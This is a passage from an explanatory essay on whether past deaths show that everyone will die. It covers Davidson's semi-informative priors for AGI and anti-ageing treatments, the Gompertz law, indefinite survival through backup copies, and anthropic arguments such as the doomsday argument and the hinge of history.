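But a count of zero is not evidence that treated people would escape death. If a million people took the drug, Broad's formula for an unexamined group would give a chance of one in 1,000,001 that all of them eventually die. This is absurd, because the drug would not protect them from drowning. For accidents and many infections, treated people would still be fairly similar to everyone before them, so the old record would stop applying only to deaths that the treatment would prevent.

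The old record also covers people who take an unproven remedy today, because they are much like Brown-Séquard's patients.

### The chance of a first effective treatment

The question is then how likely someone is to develop a treatment that halts ageing. The relevant record consists of years without success and is much shorter than the record of deaths.

Laplace's rule handles such records badly. Tom Davidson shows this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If each year of research counts as one trial, Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month counts as a trial, the chance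 within ten years is 99%. Ambitious research almost never succeeds so quickly, and the answer should not depend on whether someone counts in months or years.

Davidson's solution is to choose a realistic chance of success on the first trial, f. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n).

If f is one half, this is Laplace's rule again. If f is 1/300, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen one success in 300 trials, and each failure adds one trial to the total. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

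The formula shows how much past failure should lower our estimate of the yearly chance of success. After 126 years of failure, someone who began with f = 1/300 should lower it to 1/426, a fall of less than a third, while someone who began with f = 1/50 should lower it to 1/176, a fall of more than two-thirds. taw's "0% success rate" is therefore strong evidence against the estimates of people who expected quick success, but weaker evidence against the estimates of people who thought the problem would take centuries.

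Davidson took 1/300 and 1/50 from a list of 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts that eventually succeeded, after a median of 75 years. The optimistic figure, 1/50, implies an even chance of success within 50 years. The conservative figure, 1/300, implies a 25% chance within a century. It is lower partly because a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. Davidson called all his arguments for particular values fairly weak.

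He chose these values for AGI. But a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his forum post about the work, suggested applying the method to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends people's remaining lives faster than they use them up. Davidson agreed that the framework could be applied to other technologies. The table does this for the first treatment that halts human ageing, giving the chance that it arrives within 50 years of 2026:

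| When serious attempts began | Failed years | f = 1/300 | f = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 126 | About 10% | 22% |
| 2000 | 26 | 13% | 40% |

The start date should exclude earlier failures that give little evidence about today's chances. Starting in 1900 counts most of the twentieth century as a serious attempt, including Voronoff's grafts, while starting in 2000 treats only recent research as relevant.

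Including failures from earlier centuries lowers the estimate, but by much less than a simple count of years would. A sceptic might start in 210 BCE, when Qin Shi Huang died without his elixir. That gives more than 2,200 failures and a chance of about 2%, whichever value of f we use. Davidson rejects a similar argument for AGI, which starts in 5000 BCE, because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. When he weights each year by technological progress, the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 counts for only 139 modern years. If we add the 70 years since 1956, the chance for ageing is 9% with the lower value of f and 16% with the higher one.

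The table also assumes that halting ageing is possible. If we start with a 20% chance that it isn't, 126 years of failure raise that chance to 26% if f is 1/300, and to 47% if f is 1/50. The 50-year estimates then fall to about 8% and 12%, respectively. The optimist's estimate falls more because failure is stronger evidence of impossibility for someone who expected early success.

In a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains Davidson's framework, one reader argued that the framework is useless because a "first trial" is not clear-cut. Davidson answers this type of worry by choosing the trial and f together. For example, a forecaster can set f so that the first 20 years had a 10% chance of success. The results will then be nearly the same whether trials are measured in months or years, though the forecaster still has to choose the 10%.

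The estimates for ageing are therefore only as reliable as the choice of f, and nobody has good data for choosing it. Still, they show that a long run of failure is compatible with a chance of 10% or more, well above what most people would infer from "it has never happened".

### Davidson's forecasts for AI

Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. To get these figures, he combined several versions of the formula, some of which counted researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Laplace's rule had given 20% by 2036.

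The estimate for 2036 now looks much too low. AI systems can do a great deal of skilled intellectual work that no program could do in 2021, even if none clearly meets Davidson's full definition of AGI. Yet his method would have lowered the forecast. In its simplest version, with f = 1/300 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% at the end of 2020. After six more years without AGI, it is 2.6%. Davidson wrote in the forum discussion that his 8% would fall to about 4% if there were still no AGI by the end of 2028.

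This is because the method records only whether anyone has succeeded yet. Davidson left out evidence about how close researchers were, and described the result as a starting point that people should adjust for such evidence. He thought this adjustment would make AGI in the next few years less likely, since the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near it. Five years later, the same kind of evidence makes it more likely. The method also ignores progress in research on ageing, since a year in which scientists learn how to slow ageing in monkeys counts as one more failure, just like a year in which they learn nothing.

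## The view that the causes of death matter more than the count

A count of deaths leaves out why people died, just as Davidson's count of the years in which researchers failed leaves out what they learned. Some philosophers think the reasons matter more than the numbers. They think past cases support a prediction only while the process that produced them stays the same. Someone who wants to know whether the people now alive will die should therefore find out what kills people and whether that is likely to change.

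### The Indian prince

Hume, though better known for his trust in uniform experience, gave an early version of this view. He defended the Indian prince's disbelief in frost, but added that the reports were "not contrary to his experience". The prince had seen water only in a warm climate, and the reports described conditions he had never experienced.

Hume explains the difference in a note to the passage. The people of Sumatra had always seen their rivers flow, so they should be astonished if one froze. But they had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not reasonably be sure what it did there. Exposing water to such cold is, he writes, "making a new experiment, the consequence of which is always uncertain".

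A report is contrary to experience if it describes a different outcome than people have observed in the same circumstances, and merely outside experience if the circumstances are new. A report of a Roman farmer living to 400 would be contrary to experience, while a report of a woman living to 400 on a drug that halts ageing would be outside it.

Hume did not apply the distinction to death. In the same chapter he says that all men must die and that lead cannot "of itself" stay suspended in the air, and that only a miracle could prevent either. The words "of itself" allow for something else, such as a rope, to hold the lead up. He put no such condition on death, perhaps because nobody in 1748 could describe anything that would keep an old man from dying.

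### Why one case is sometimes enough

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, asked why a single case sometimes justifies a general conclusion when thousands of cases sometimes do not. If a careful chemist announces the properties of a new substance, other chemists expect every sample to behave the same way, even if the chemist tested only one. Yet Mill thought that one reliable witness who had examined a grey crow in an unexplored region should outweigh every black crow ever seen. He wrote that whoever could explain the difference had "solved the problem of induction".

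Mill noticed that the number of cases could not explain why people trust some records more than others. Every swan Europeans had seen was white, but they were wrong to conclude that all swans were. Their record of men with heads above their shoulders had a reported exception, because the Roman naturalist Pliny had described men with heads below them. Most people would still trust the second record more, and Mill agreed, since a bird's colour varies much more easily than the position of a man's head.

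The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill by comparing two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inductions about bismuth and wax have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, and the second is weak. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject, rather than any general rule, justify an induction. He considers a rule that allows induction only from "uniform" classes, but finds that nobody can define "uniform" without either mentioning such facts or being circular.

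In *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, McCaskey agrees with much of this but disputes that it is new. He says theories of this kind prevailed throughout antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-1800s, and names Aristotle and Francis Bacon among the writers who held them.

At least two facts justify inferences from past deaths. Human bodies age, which supports the prediction that no one will live much past 122. And a severe enough injury or infection will kill anyone, which supports only the prediction that people will die eventually.

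In Mill's example, night has always given way to day, but only because the sun keeps shining and the earth keeps turning. If the sun went out, night could last for ever. Old age has likewise killed everyone who did not die of something else first, but that pattern depends on the body continuing to age.

### Russell's chicken

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912) gave the best-known warning against relying on a count of past cases in *The Problems of Philosophy*. In his example, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell used the example to show that repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same, whether or not they have good reason to.

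Laplace's rule would not have helped. After 99 feedings, it gives a 100/101 chance of another, or about 99%, and that figure is highest on the morning the chicken dies. Someone who knew why farmers keep chickens would have concluded from the same 99 days that the feedings would soon end, because a well-fed chicken is nearly ready to eat.

Russell also separates rough rules from the laws that explain them. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" is a rough rule, and balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions to it. The laws of motion and gravitation explain why balloons rise as well as why stones fall, so the exceptions do not break any law. "No one lives much past 122" could be a rough rule of the same kind. If a drug stopped ageing, the same biology should explain why untreated people grow old and treated people do not.

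Russell argued that reasoning from causes also depends on trusting past cases. The only reason to expect the laws of motion to hold tomorrow, he wrote, is that they have held so far. They have far more evidence behind them than a record of sunrises does, because sunrise is only one of countless events that fit them. Similarly, the biology of ageing is supported by experiments with cells, worms and mice as well as by human deaths.

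Norton accepts that the facts behind one induction need support from other inductions. In a draft chapter in *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2025) compares such facts to the two sides of an arch, which hold each other up, and he considers the circularity harmless. Philosophers who want a justification of induction from scratch may not be satisfied. But if their doubts are sound, they apply equally to the prediction that everyone will die and the prediction that a drug will work.

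### The Gompertz law

The most important fact about the process that kills people is how the risk of dying changes with age. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary, showed that this risk rises by a roughly constant proportion each year through adult life. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years from around age 30.

Suppose that a 35-year-old has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within the year, which is fairly typical of rich countries. Doubling this every eight years, and multiplying together the chances of surviving each year, gives these results:

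| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Share of 35-year-olds who reach this age |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 51 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 67 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 83 | 6.4% | 49% |
| 99 | 26% | 5% |
| 107 | 51% | 0.14% |

The doubling can't continue after that, because eight more years of it would take the yearly chance of death above 100%. In real populations the increase slows, and the chance levels off near one half.

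This is enough to explain why no one is known to have passed 122. The doubling leaves very few people alive at 110, and if half of them die each year, only one in 4,096 will reach 122. Researchers have verified the ages of no more than a few thousand people who reached 110, so we would expect about one of them to get that far, and Jeanne Calment did. The explanation works without a biological barrier at 122, although it does not rule one out.

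The law also shows why medicine can improve greatly without producing very long lives. If doctors halved the hazard at every age in the table, a 75-year-old would have the hazard a 67-year-old has now, and people would typically live about eight years longer. Halving it again would add another eight years. For people to reach 200, a treatment would have to stop or greatly slow the doubling of the hazard with age, and no medicine in the record of deaths did that.

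People who judged their chances of survival by counting the days they had already lived would make the chicken's mistake. If each day is treated as a trial, Laplace's rule would make death seem less likely with every birthday. It gives a 35-year-old a 2.8% chance of dying within a year and an 83-year-old a 1.2% chance, while the table gives 0.1% and 6.4%.

### Life without ageing

If the doubling stopped, people would still die of accidents, violence and some diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how long they would live. He weighs the dangers of superintelligent AI against the lives that better medicine could save. To estimate the medical benefit, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

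In developed countries that hazard is about 0.05% to 0.08% a year, and most of the deaths have external causes. If the hazard stays constant, the average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard. Bostrom uses 0.07%, which gives about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

Many people would die well before the average, and a few would live far beyond it:

| Years from now | Share still alive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93% |
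| 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% |

The last figure depends heavily on the annual risk of death. At 0.08%, only 0.03% of people would survive 10,000 years, while at 0.05%, 0.7% would.

Bostrom calls his assumption conservative, because the same technology could also prevent many accidents and infections. But it may also be optimistic, because death rates from a few peaceful decades barely reflect disasters that happen once in several centuries, and someone who lived for 1,400 years would probably face several of them. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population every 200 years would add about 0.05% to the average yearly hazard and cut the average life from 1,400 years to about 830.

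Even so, everyone now alive would eventually die. If all 8.2 billion of us had a constant 0.07% risk of dying each year, about 7.5 million would still be alive after 10,000 years, and the last would die after roughly 33,000.

But the claim would have lost most of its practical meaning. People who hear that they will die like everyone before them usually take it to mean that they have some decades left, their abilities will decline, and their children will outlive them. None of that follows from a hazard of 0.07%. More than nine in ten 20-year-olds would break Calment's record, and a person aged 900 could expect to live as many more years as a person aged 20.

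### The condition for never dying

A constant yearly risk of death, however small, makes death certain in the end. This is a reason to expect everyone to die that does not depend on how many people have already died. A person could have some chance of living forever only if the risk kept falling fast enough.

Anders Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, set out the mathematics. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each period. As long as no single period is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero only if the hazards of all the periods add up to a finite total. The table compares three people who each have a 10% chance of dying in their first century:

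| Hazard in successive centuries | Alive after 1,000 years | Alive after 100 million years | Alive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 35% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 74% | 24% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, the hazard is 10% divided by the number of the century. It falls towards zero, but the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so death is still certain, though it may take an extraordinarily long time. In the third row, the hazard halves every century, so the sum never exceeds 20%, and the person has an 81% chance of never dying.

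No medical treatment could plausibly achieve this alone. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that any finite treatment leaves some random events that it cannot prevent. They suggest backup copies instead. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, and survivors replace lost copies, the chance of losing every copy in a given century is 1% with two copies and 0.1% with three. The number of copies has to keep growing, but only with the logarithm of time. At this level of risk, adding one copy each time the elapsed time grew fivefold would be enough, which comes to about nine copies after 100 million years.

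The proposal applies most naturally to data. Nobody can copy a person, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person or only someone very similar. The calculation also assumes that the copies do not share risks. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, and note that if such a risk never falls towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible. One such risk is that the universe may eventually be unable to sustain life or stored information.

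Stopping ageing would therefore not be enough to refute the claim that everyone will die. People would also have to keep reducing every other risk of death towards zero for ever, including risks that nobody has thought of.

### Claims of a new mechanism

If new circumstances put a case outside the record, anyone can dismiss the record by claiming that the circumstances are new. A seller of elixirs can always say that no one has tried this particular herb. Hume met a version of this problem in his own lifetime, over his example of an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors*, early critics objected that miracles were no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's, and so Hume could be as wrong about the resurrection as the prince was about frost.

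A claim that the circumstances have changed is a factual claim, however, so it needs evidence. Norton says that scientists may adopt a hypothesis without support to make progress, but that they then take on an "inductive debt" and must later find independent evidence for the hypothesis or give up both it and whatever they built on it. His example is the ancient assumption that compounds inherit their properties from their elements, which Aristotle used to derive earth, air, fire and water. The assumption lasted for about two thousand years without independent evidence, and chemists eventually abandoned it.

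One way to support such a claim is to find existing examples. The prince could have sent someone to Muscovy in winter. For ageing, the nearest equivalents are animals whose risk of death hardly rises with age. These seem to include captive naked mole-rats and some species of hydra, a tiny freshwater animal. They show that living things do not have to follow the Gompertz law, but not that anyone can stop humans from following it. The elixir seller has no comparable example.

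Another way is to look for partial success. The drug rapamycin has modestly lengthened the lives of mice in controlled trials, whereas Brown-Séquard's only evidence was his own impression that he felt stronger. The mice still aged, so the trials are evidence that people can slow ageing in a mammal, but not that they can stop it.

The Gompertz law lets researchers test a treatment on people without waiting for anyone to turn 150. Among 10,000 people aged 75 with the hazards in the table, about 3,040 should die over the next eight years, as their hazard doubles from 3.2% to 6.4%. If a treatment held it at 3.2%, only about 2,290 would die. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 750 deaths in groups of that size. Researchers would still need a comparison group to make sure the treated people had not been healthier to begin with, and the result would not show that the effect lasted beyond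 eight years.

Some real changes would show no partial success beforehand. Hume noted that water does not harden gradually as it cools but stays liquid until it reaches the freezing point, so a prince who cooled a bowl of it by a few degrees would have seen nothing to make him believe in ice. Similarly, a treatment for ageing could have no measurable effect until it repaired several kinds of damage together. In that case, early failures would be weak evidence against it, but its supporters would also have little evidence to offer doubters.

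## The view that you should reason as a typical human

Most people expect to die, even if they have never heard of the Gompertz law. In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) asks why, since none of us has experienced our own death. He answers that each of us seems to be an ordinary human, so we can learn about ourselves from what happens to other people. In the same way, Simpson doesn't know his own blood type, but he puts the chance that it is AB negative below 1%, because fewer than 1% of people have that type.

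Some philosophers and physicists apply the same reasoning to questions that no record of past cases can answer directly, such as how many humans will ever live and whether our time is special.

### The self-sampling assumption

Bostrom named the rule behind this reasoning the self-sampling assumption. Under it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class.

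Simpson supports the rule with a series of cases. People who list their country of birth, blood type and hair colour will mostly find that they belong to the larger groups. Someone who lost their memory and had to guess where they were born should therefore favour populous countries. If humans had settled other planets, that person should favour populous planets too. Simpson thinks this would hold even if the inhabitants of those planets had evolved separately.

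Some critics object that nobody actually draws people at random. *Against Self-Location* (2024) applies this objection to the claim that we probably live in a computer simulation. It argues that no physical process places a person in either a real life or a simulated one, so people may think they are probably simulated, but can just as reasonably think they are not. The paper treats the doomsday argument, described below, the same way.

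Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, answer that the rule does not need a real lottery. A game-show contestant who faces three closed doors can give each a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone chose the door at random. But the contestant knows how many doors there are, while the total number of humans is the unknown that the doomsday argument is meant to estimate.

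### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at a similar one. They concluded that humanity is more likely to die out soon than we would otherwise think.

Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* explains the idea with two drums of numbered tickets, one holding 100 tickets and the other a billion. A blindfolded person pulls number 14 from one of them. The ticket almost certainly came from the smaller drum, because a ticket from the larger one would usually have a far higher number.

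In the argument, the tickets are people and the number is your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) considers a version with only two possibilities, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. Suppose you start by thinking these equally likely. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so your rank is near 117 billion. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having exactly your rank if the total is 200 billion, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is 200 trillion. Your rank is 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total, so the odds shift from even to 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

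People who start with a different prior end up somewhere else:

| Prior for the smaller total | Probability after considering birth rank |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Brewer and colleagues accept this use of birth rank but call its effect modest, because a strong prior can easily outweigh it. That happens in the last row, but justifying a prior of one in a million would take very good evidence about the distant future, which nobody has.

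Gott's version of the argument works without a list of hypotheses. Half of all humans will fall in the middle half of the birth order, so there is a 50% chance that you do. If you do, the 117 billion births so far are between a quarter and three-quarters of the total. Scientific American calculates that, at 132 million births a year, the last human would then be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now.

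Gott also applied the rule to years instead of births. If our species is 200,000 years old, the 50% range runs from about 67,000 to 600,000 years from now, more than 200 times as far away as the range based on births. The calculation from births assumes that we are typical among people, while the calculation from years assumes that the present is a typical moment in time.

The method has had some successes. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated a 50% chance that it would last between 2.67 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he predicted how long 44 New York stage shows would run, and all 37 that closed by 2001 fell within his ranges. These cases show that the rule works when someone encounters a thing at a moment unconnected with its age. Critics dispute that our births are random moments in human history, and these cases do not show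 that they are.

A common objection is that an early human would have got the wrong answer. The millionth person to be born could have used the rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 20 million people would ever live. Simpson replies that a method with 95% confidence should fail 5% of the time. Whatever the final total, 95% of all humans would be right to say that it is at most 20 times their own birth rank, and only the earliest 5% would be wrong. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish whether we are among that 5%, as we would be if more than about 2.3 trillion people will ever live.

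### The self-indication assumption

The best-known reply to the doomsday argument adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. A world with 200 trillion humans has 1,000 times as many places for you to occupy as a world with 200 billion, so your existence favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the two cancel and leave the even odds you started with. Olum concludes that the chance of a disaster is whatever the evidence about possible disasters suggests.

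Olum tests the two rules on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With the self-sampling assumption alone, you should be 99% sure of heads, because only 1% of people would be in those rooms after tails. If you also use the self-indication assumption, you should think heads and tails equally likely.

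The same coin toss could be run by an experimenter, instead of God, who picks her subjects from a very large pool. If she picks at random, being in the experiment at all is evidence for tails, because tails requires a hundred times as many people, and the answer is 50%. If she had decided to include you however the coin landed, your presence is not evidence either way, and the answer is 99%. The doomsday argument therefore assumes that your existence was guaranteed, however many people there turn out to be. Olum objects that not everyone could reason this way, because after tails at least 990 of the thousand people would have had no such guarantee.

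Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, makes a similar distinction with smaller numbers. In a prison with one block of two cells and one of six, all occupied, a prisoner who learns only that his cell is number 2 is equally likely to be in either block. But if someone picks at random between an urn of two numbered balls and an urn of six, then draws ball 2, there is a 75% chance that the urn is the one with two balls. Garisto argues that being a human is more like being a prisoner than like drawing a ball, so birth rank should not change our forecast.

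Critics of the self-sampling assumption also ask who counts as an observer. In another of Olum's examples, tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. If chimpanzees count, a human in one of the first ten rooms should again be 99% sure of heads. If they don't, the human should be 50% sure. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on the mental abilities of chimpanzees. Simpson replies that different reference classes answer different questions. A person could use the number of Scots born south of them to estimate the number born north of them, then do the same for Europeans and for humans, and the three estimates would not conflict. Brewer and colleagues agree, as long as the class is large enough for the question. This removes the contradiction, but anyone who wants a single date for the end of humanity still has to decide who is human.

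Both rules have strange consequences. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) recounts Bostrom's story of a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two theories left, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to decide between them with a cheap experiment when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

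Using the self-sampling assumption without the self-indication assumption is no better. Olum imagines a nearby star with a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. People resolve to colonise space and multiply the total number of humans by 1,000 if it explodes. The doomsday argument implies that we would be surprisingly early humans if the star exploded, so the chance of an explosion falls from 90% to about 0.9%. But a plan made on Earth cannot affect whether a star explodes, especially if it has already exploded and its light has not reached us.

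### Simpson's version

Simpson argues that his version of the doomsday argument works with or without the self-indication assumption. He says that your existence may be evidence for a universe with more observers, but that such a universe could have more civilisations rather than larger ones.

Suppose there are two possible universes, each with 200 trillion observers. One has 1,000 civilisations of 200 billion people, and the other has a single civilisation of 200 trillion. The first universe has 1,000 people who were the 117 billionth to be born in their civilisation, while the second has only one. Your birth rank therefore favours small civilisations by 1,000 to 1. The self-indication assumption doesn't cancel this, because the two universes have the same number of observers.

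Simpson applies this to a wide range of possible civilisation sizes and finds that the chance of the total number of humans exceeding k times the number born so far is 1/k. There is therefore an even chance that the total will be more than double the number so far, and a 10% chance that it will be more than ten times that number. With about 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year in future, this gives a 0.2% risk of extinction per year, or 13% by 2100. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about another 700 years.

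Simpson's result depends on comparing universes with the same number of observers. If instead both universes have 1,000 civilisations, with 200 billion people in each civilisation in one universe and 200 trillion in the other, then each universe contains 1,000 people whose birth rank is 117 billion. Your rank then favours neither universe, and the cancellation returns. This comparison seems more natural, because the number of planets that produce a civilisation depends mostly on chemistry and evolution, not on how long civilisations last. Without a reason to expect more civilisations in universes where they are smaller, Simpson's 0.2% has little support.

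Even if he is right, his argument limits how many people will be born, not how long humanity will last. Simpson notes that if technology extended lives almost indefinitely, birth rates could fall and humanity could last far longer. At a million births a year, another 117 billion births would take 117,000 years. The doomsday argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that people could live for centuries.

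Simpson adds that this way out fails if the reference class consists of "observer-moments", short stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole people, because that version does count against very long lives. Bostrom calculated that people who do not age would live 1,400 years on average. Only about 3% of the moments in such a life come before the age of 40, compared with half of those in an 80-year life, so on this version a 40-year-old should favour the shorter life by 17.5 to 1. But the longer life contains 17.5 times as many moments, so the self-indication assumption cancels this too.

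### The temporal Copernican principle

Sceptics can also use typicality to argue against radical change of any kind. In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, criticised the historian Yuval Noah Harari for predicting that AI would soon transform human life. deBoer supposed that human history will last 300,000 years, including 50,000 still to come, and that Harari will live for 100. He put Harari's lifetime at 0.33% of the total and asked why anyone should assume this small part is special. He named his principle after the rule in cosmology that humans are not privileged observers of the universe.

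The correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, so the argument is ten times stronger than deBoer thought, if it works at all. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, pointed out the error, but his main objection was that important events are not spread evenly over the years. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, he wrote, when a false alarm nearly led to nuclear war. That was within deBoer's lifetime. (Alexander called this a "three-in-a-thousand" coincidence, repeating the mistake he had just corrected. It should be three in ten thousand.)

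Alexander sorted events by what they are spread over:

| Spread evenly over | Example | Chance that it falls in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| People | The life of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical advances | The most important invention so far | 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. The 15% is a judgment based on several measures of progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, which is two-thirds of all the growth there has ever been. Alexander thought proportional growth was a better measure, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. About 20% of growth by that measure happened during deBoer's life. Productivity figures, which show a slowdown since the middle of the twentieth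 century, gave about 15%.

He then considered the "singularity", defined as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15% and got about a 30% chance of one happening in a given present-day lifetime. This is about 900 times deBoer's corrected figure, and nearly all the difference comes from counting technical advances instead of years.

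Alexander's categories are better than a simple count of years, but his percentages leave out the future. He recognised this problem for the end of humanity. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been alive to see it, but that does not mean it has a 7% chance of happening. The 15% has the same problem, because one present-day lifetime contains a smaller share of technical progress if most of that progress is still to come. The 30% is therefore only a rough starting point, and Alexander warned that such priors are easily overturned. He wrote that a newborn has a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, but should forget that figure on seeing the Hollywood sign through the window.

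deBoer, who later offered a wager about AI, replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that by Alexander's reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. He also argued that progress has slowed since about 1970. Among his examples is the share of American babies who died in their first year, which fell from about 15% in the 1910s to 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010.

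The fall in infant deaths did slow in absolute terms, since the first drop saved about 12 babies in every 100 and the second saved two. The proportional difference is small, with the rate falling to about a sixth of its earlier level in the first period and to about a quarter in the second. The example also counts against the principle. deBoer says that someone from 1910 would have found the world of 1960 utterly transformed. If so, anyone in 1910 who assumed that their own time was nothing special would have been badly wrong.

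In the same essay, deBoer also expects that "we're all going to die". The temporal Copernican principle gives this little support. A treatment that halts ageing would be a technical advance, so if typicality is any guide to when it will arrive, the relevant measure is progress in biology and medicine, not years of human history.

### The most influential people who will ever live

William MacAskill (2020) makes a more careful argument of this kind in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* Some writers believe the present generation could decide humanity's whole future, either by avoiding extinction or by permanently setting the values of everyone who comes later. MacAskill measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. He then asks how likely it is that we are among the million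 most influential people who will ever live.

If humans settle the galaxy, a trillion trillion people could still be to come. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that favours our being so influential by about ten million to one. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by only about three to one, and he does not think that informal arguments about the future can provide evidence millions of times stronger.

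MacAskill adds that people who conclude they live at the most important time ever should suspect their own reasoning. Similarly, someone who deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it, because a forgotten shuffle is much more likely than a shuffle that produces that order. He also argues that influence has grown over time as knowledge has increased, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do.

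MacAskill admits that the present is unusual in ways that make it more likely to be the most influential time ever. We all live on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2% growth a year, in 10,000 years it would have to produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He considers these facts good evidence that our time is quite influential, but not that it is the most influential.

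Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill gets such tiny probabilities by assuming a vast future. Many people believe this century is critical because humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, we have a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility alone adds about 1 in 77,000 (10% of 1/7,700) to the overall probability, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

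We must work out the chance for each possible population and then average the chances. Averaging the populations first gives the wrong answer, because a small chance of an enormous future population accounts for most of the average population but hardly affects the average chance.

Mogensen had used the same intuition in *Doomsday rings twice* to reach a bleaker conclusion. If about 10 billion people live through the critical period, they would be 10% of 100 billion humans but only 0.01% of 100 trillion. Our apparent importance therefore favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1. He argues that the self-indication assumption defeats the version based on birth rank but not this one, though we can avoid the conclusion by doubting that we have much power over the distant future. We cannot tell from typicality alone whether humanity will end soon or we are less important than we think.

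### One life and one species

The philosopher Alasdair Richmond thought forecasting your own death was different from forecasting humanity's, because "data about lifespans is in plentiful supply". Simpson answers that such data are relevant to you only if you assume you are typical. He argues that if you assume this about your own life, you should assume it about your species too.

Simpson is right that both forecasts assume typicality, but they use that assumption differently. He could estimate his chance of being AB negative because other people had already had their blood tested. If nobody had ever been tested, he could still have considered himself typical, but he would have had no idea how common the type was. Similarly, assuming you are typical lets you apply the record of human lifespans to yourself, but that record has to come from observing other people.

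Almost all of the precision in a forecast of someone's lifespan comes from observing other lives. For a 40-year-old who knows nothing about how long other people live, Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of dying between 53 and 160, and a 10% chance of living past 400. Someone who has seen the death rates of a rich country knows that about four in five 40-year-olds there will die between 67 and 99.

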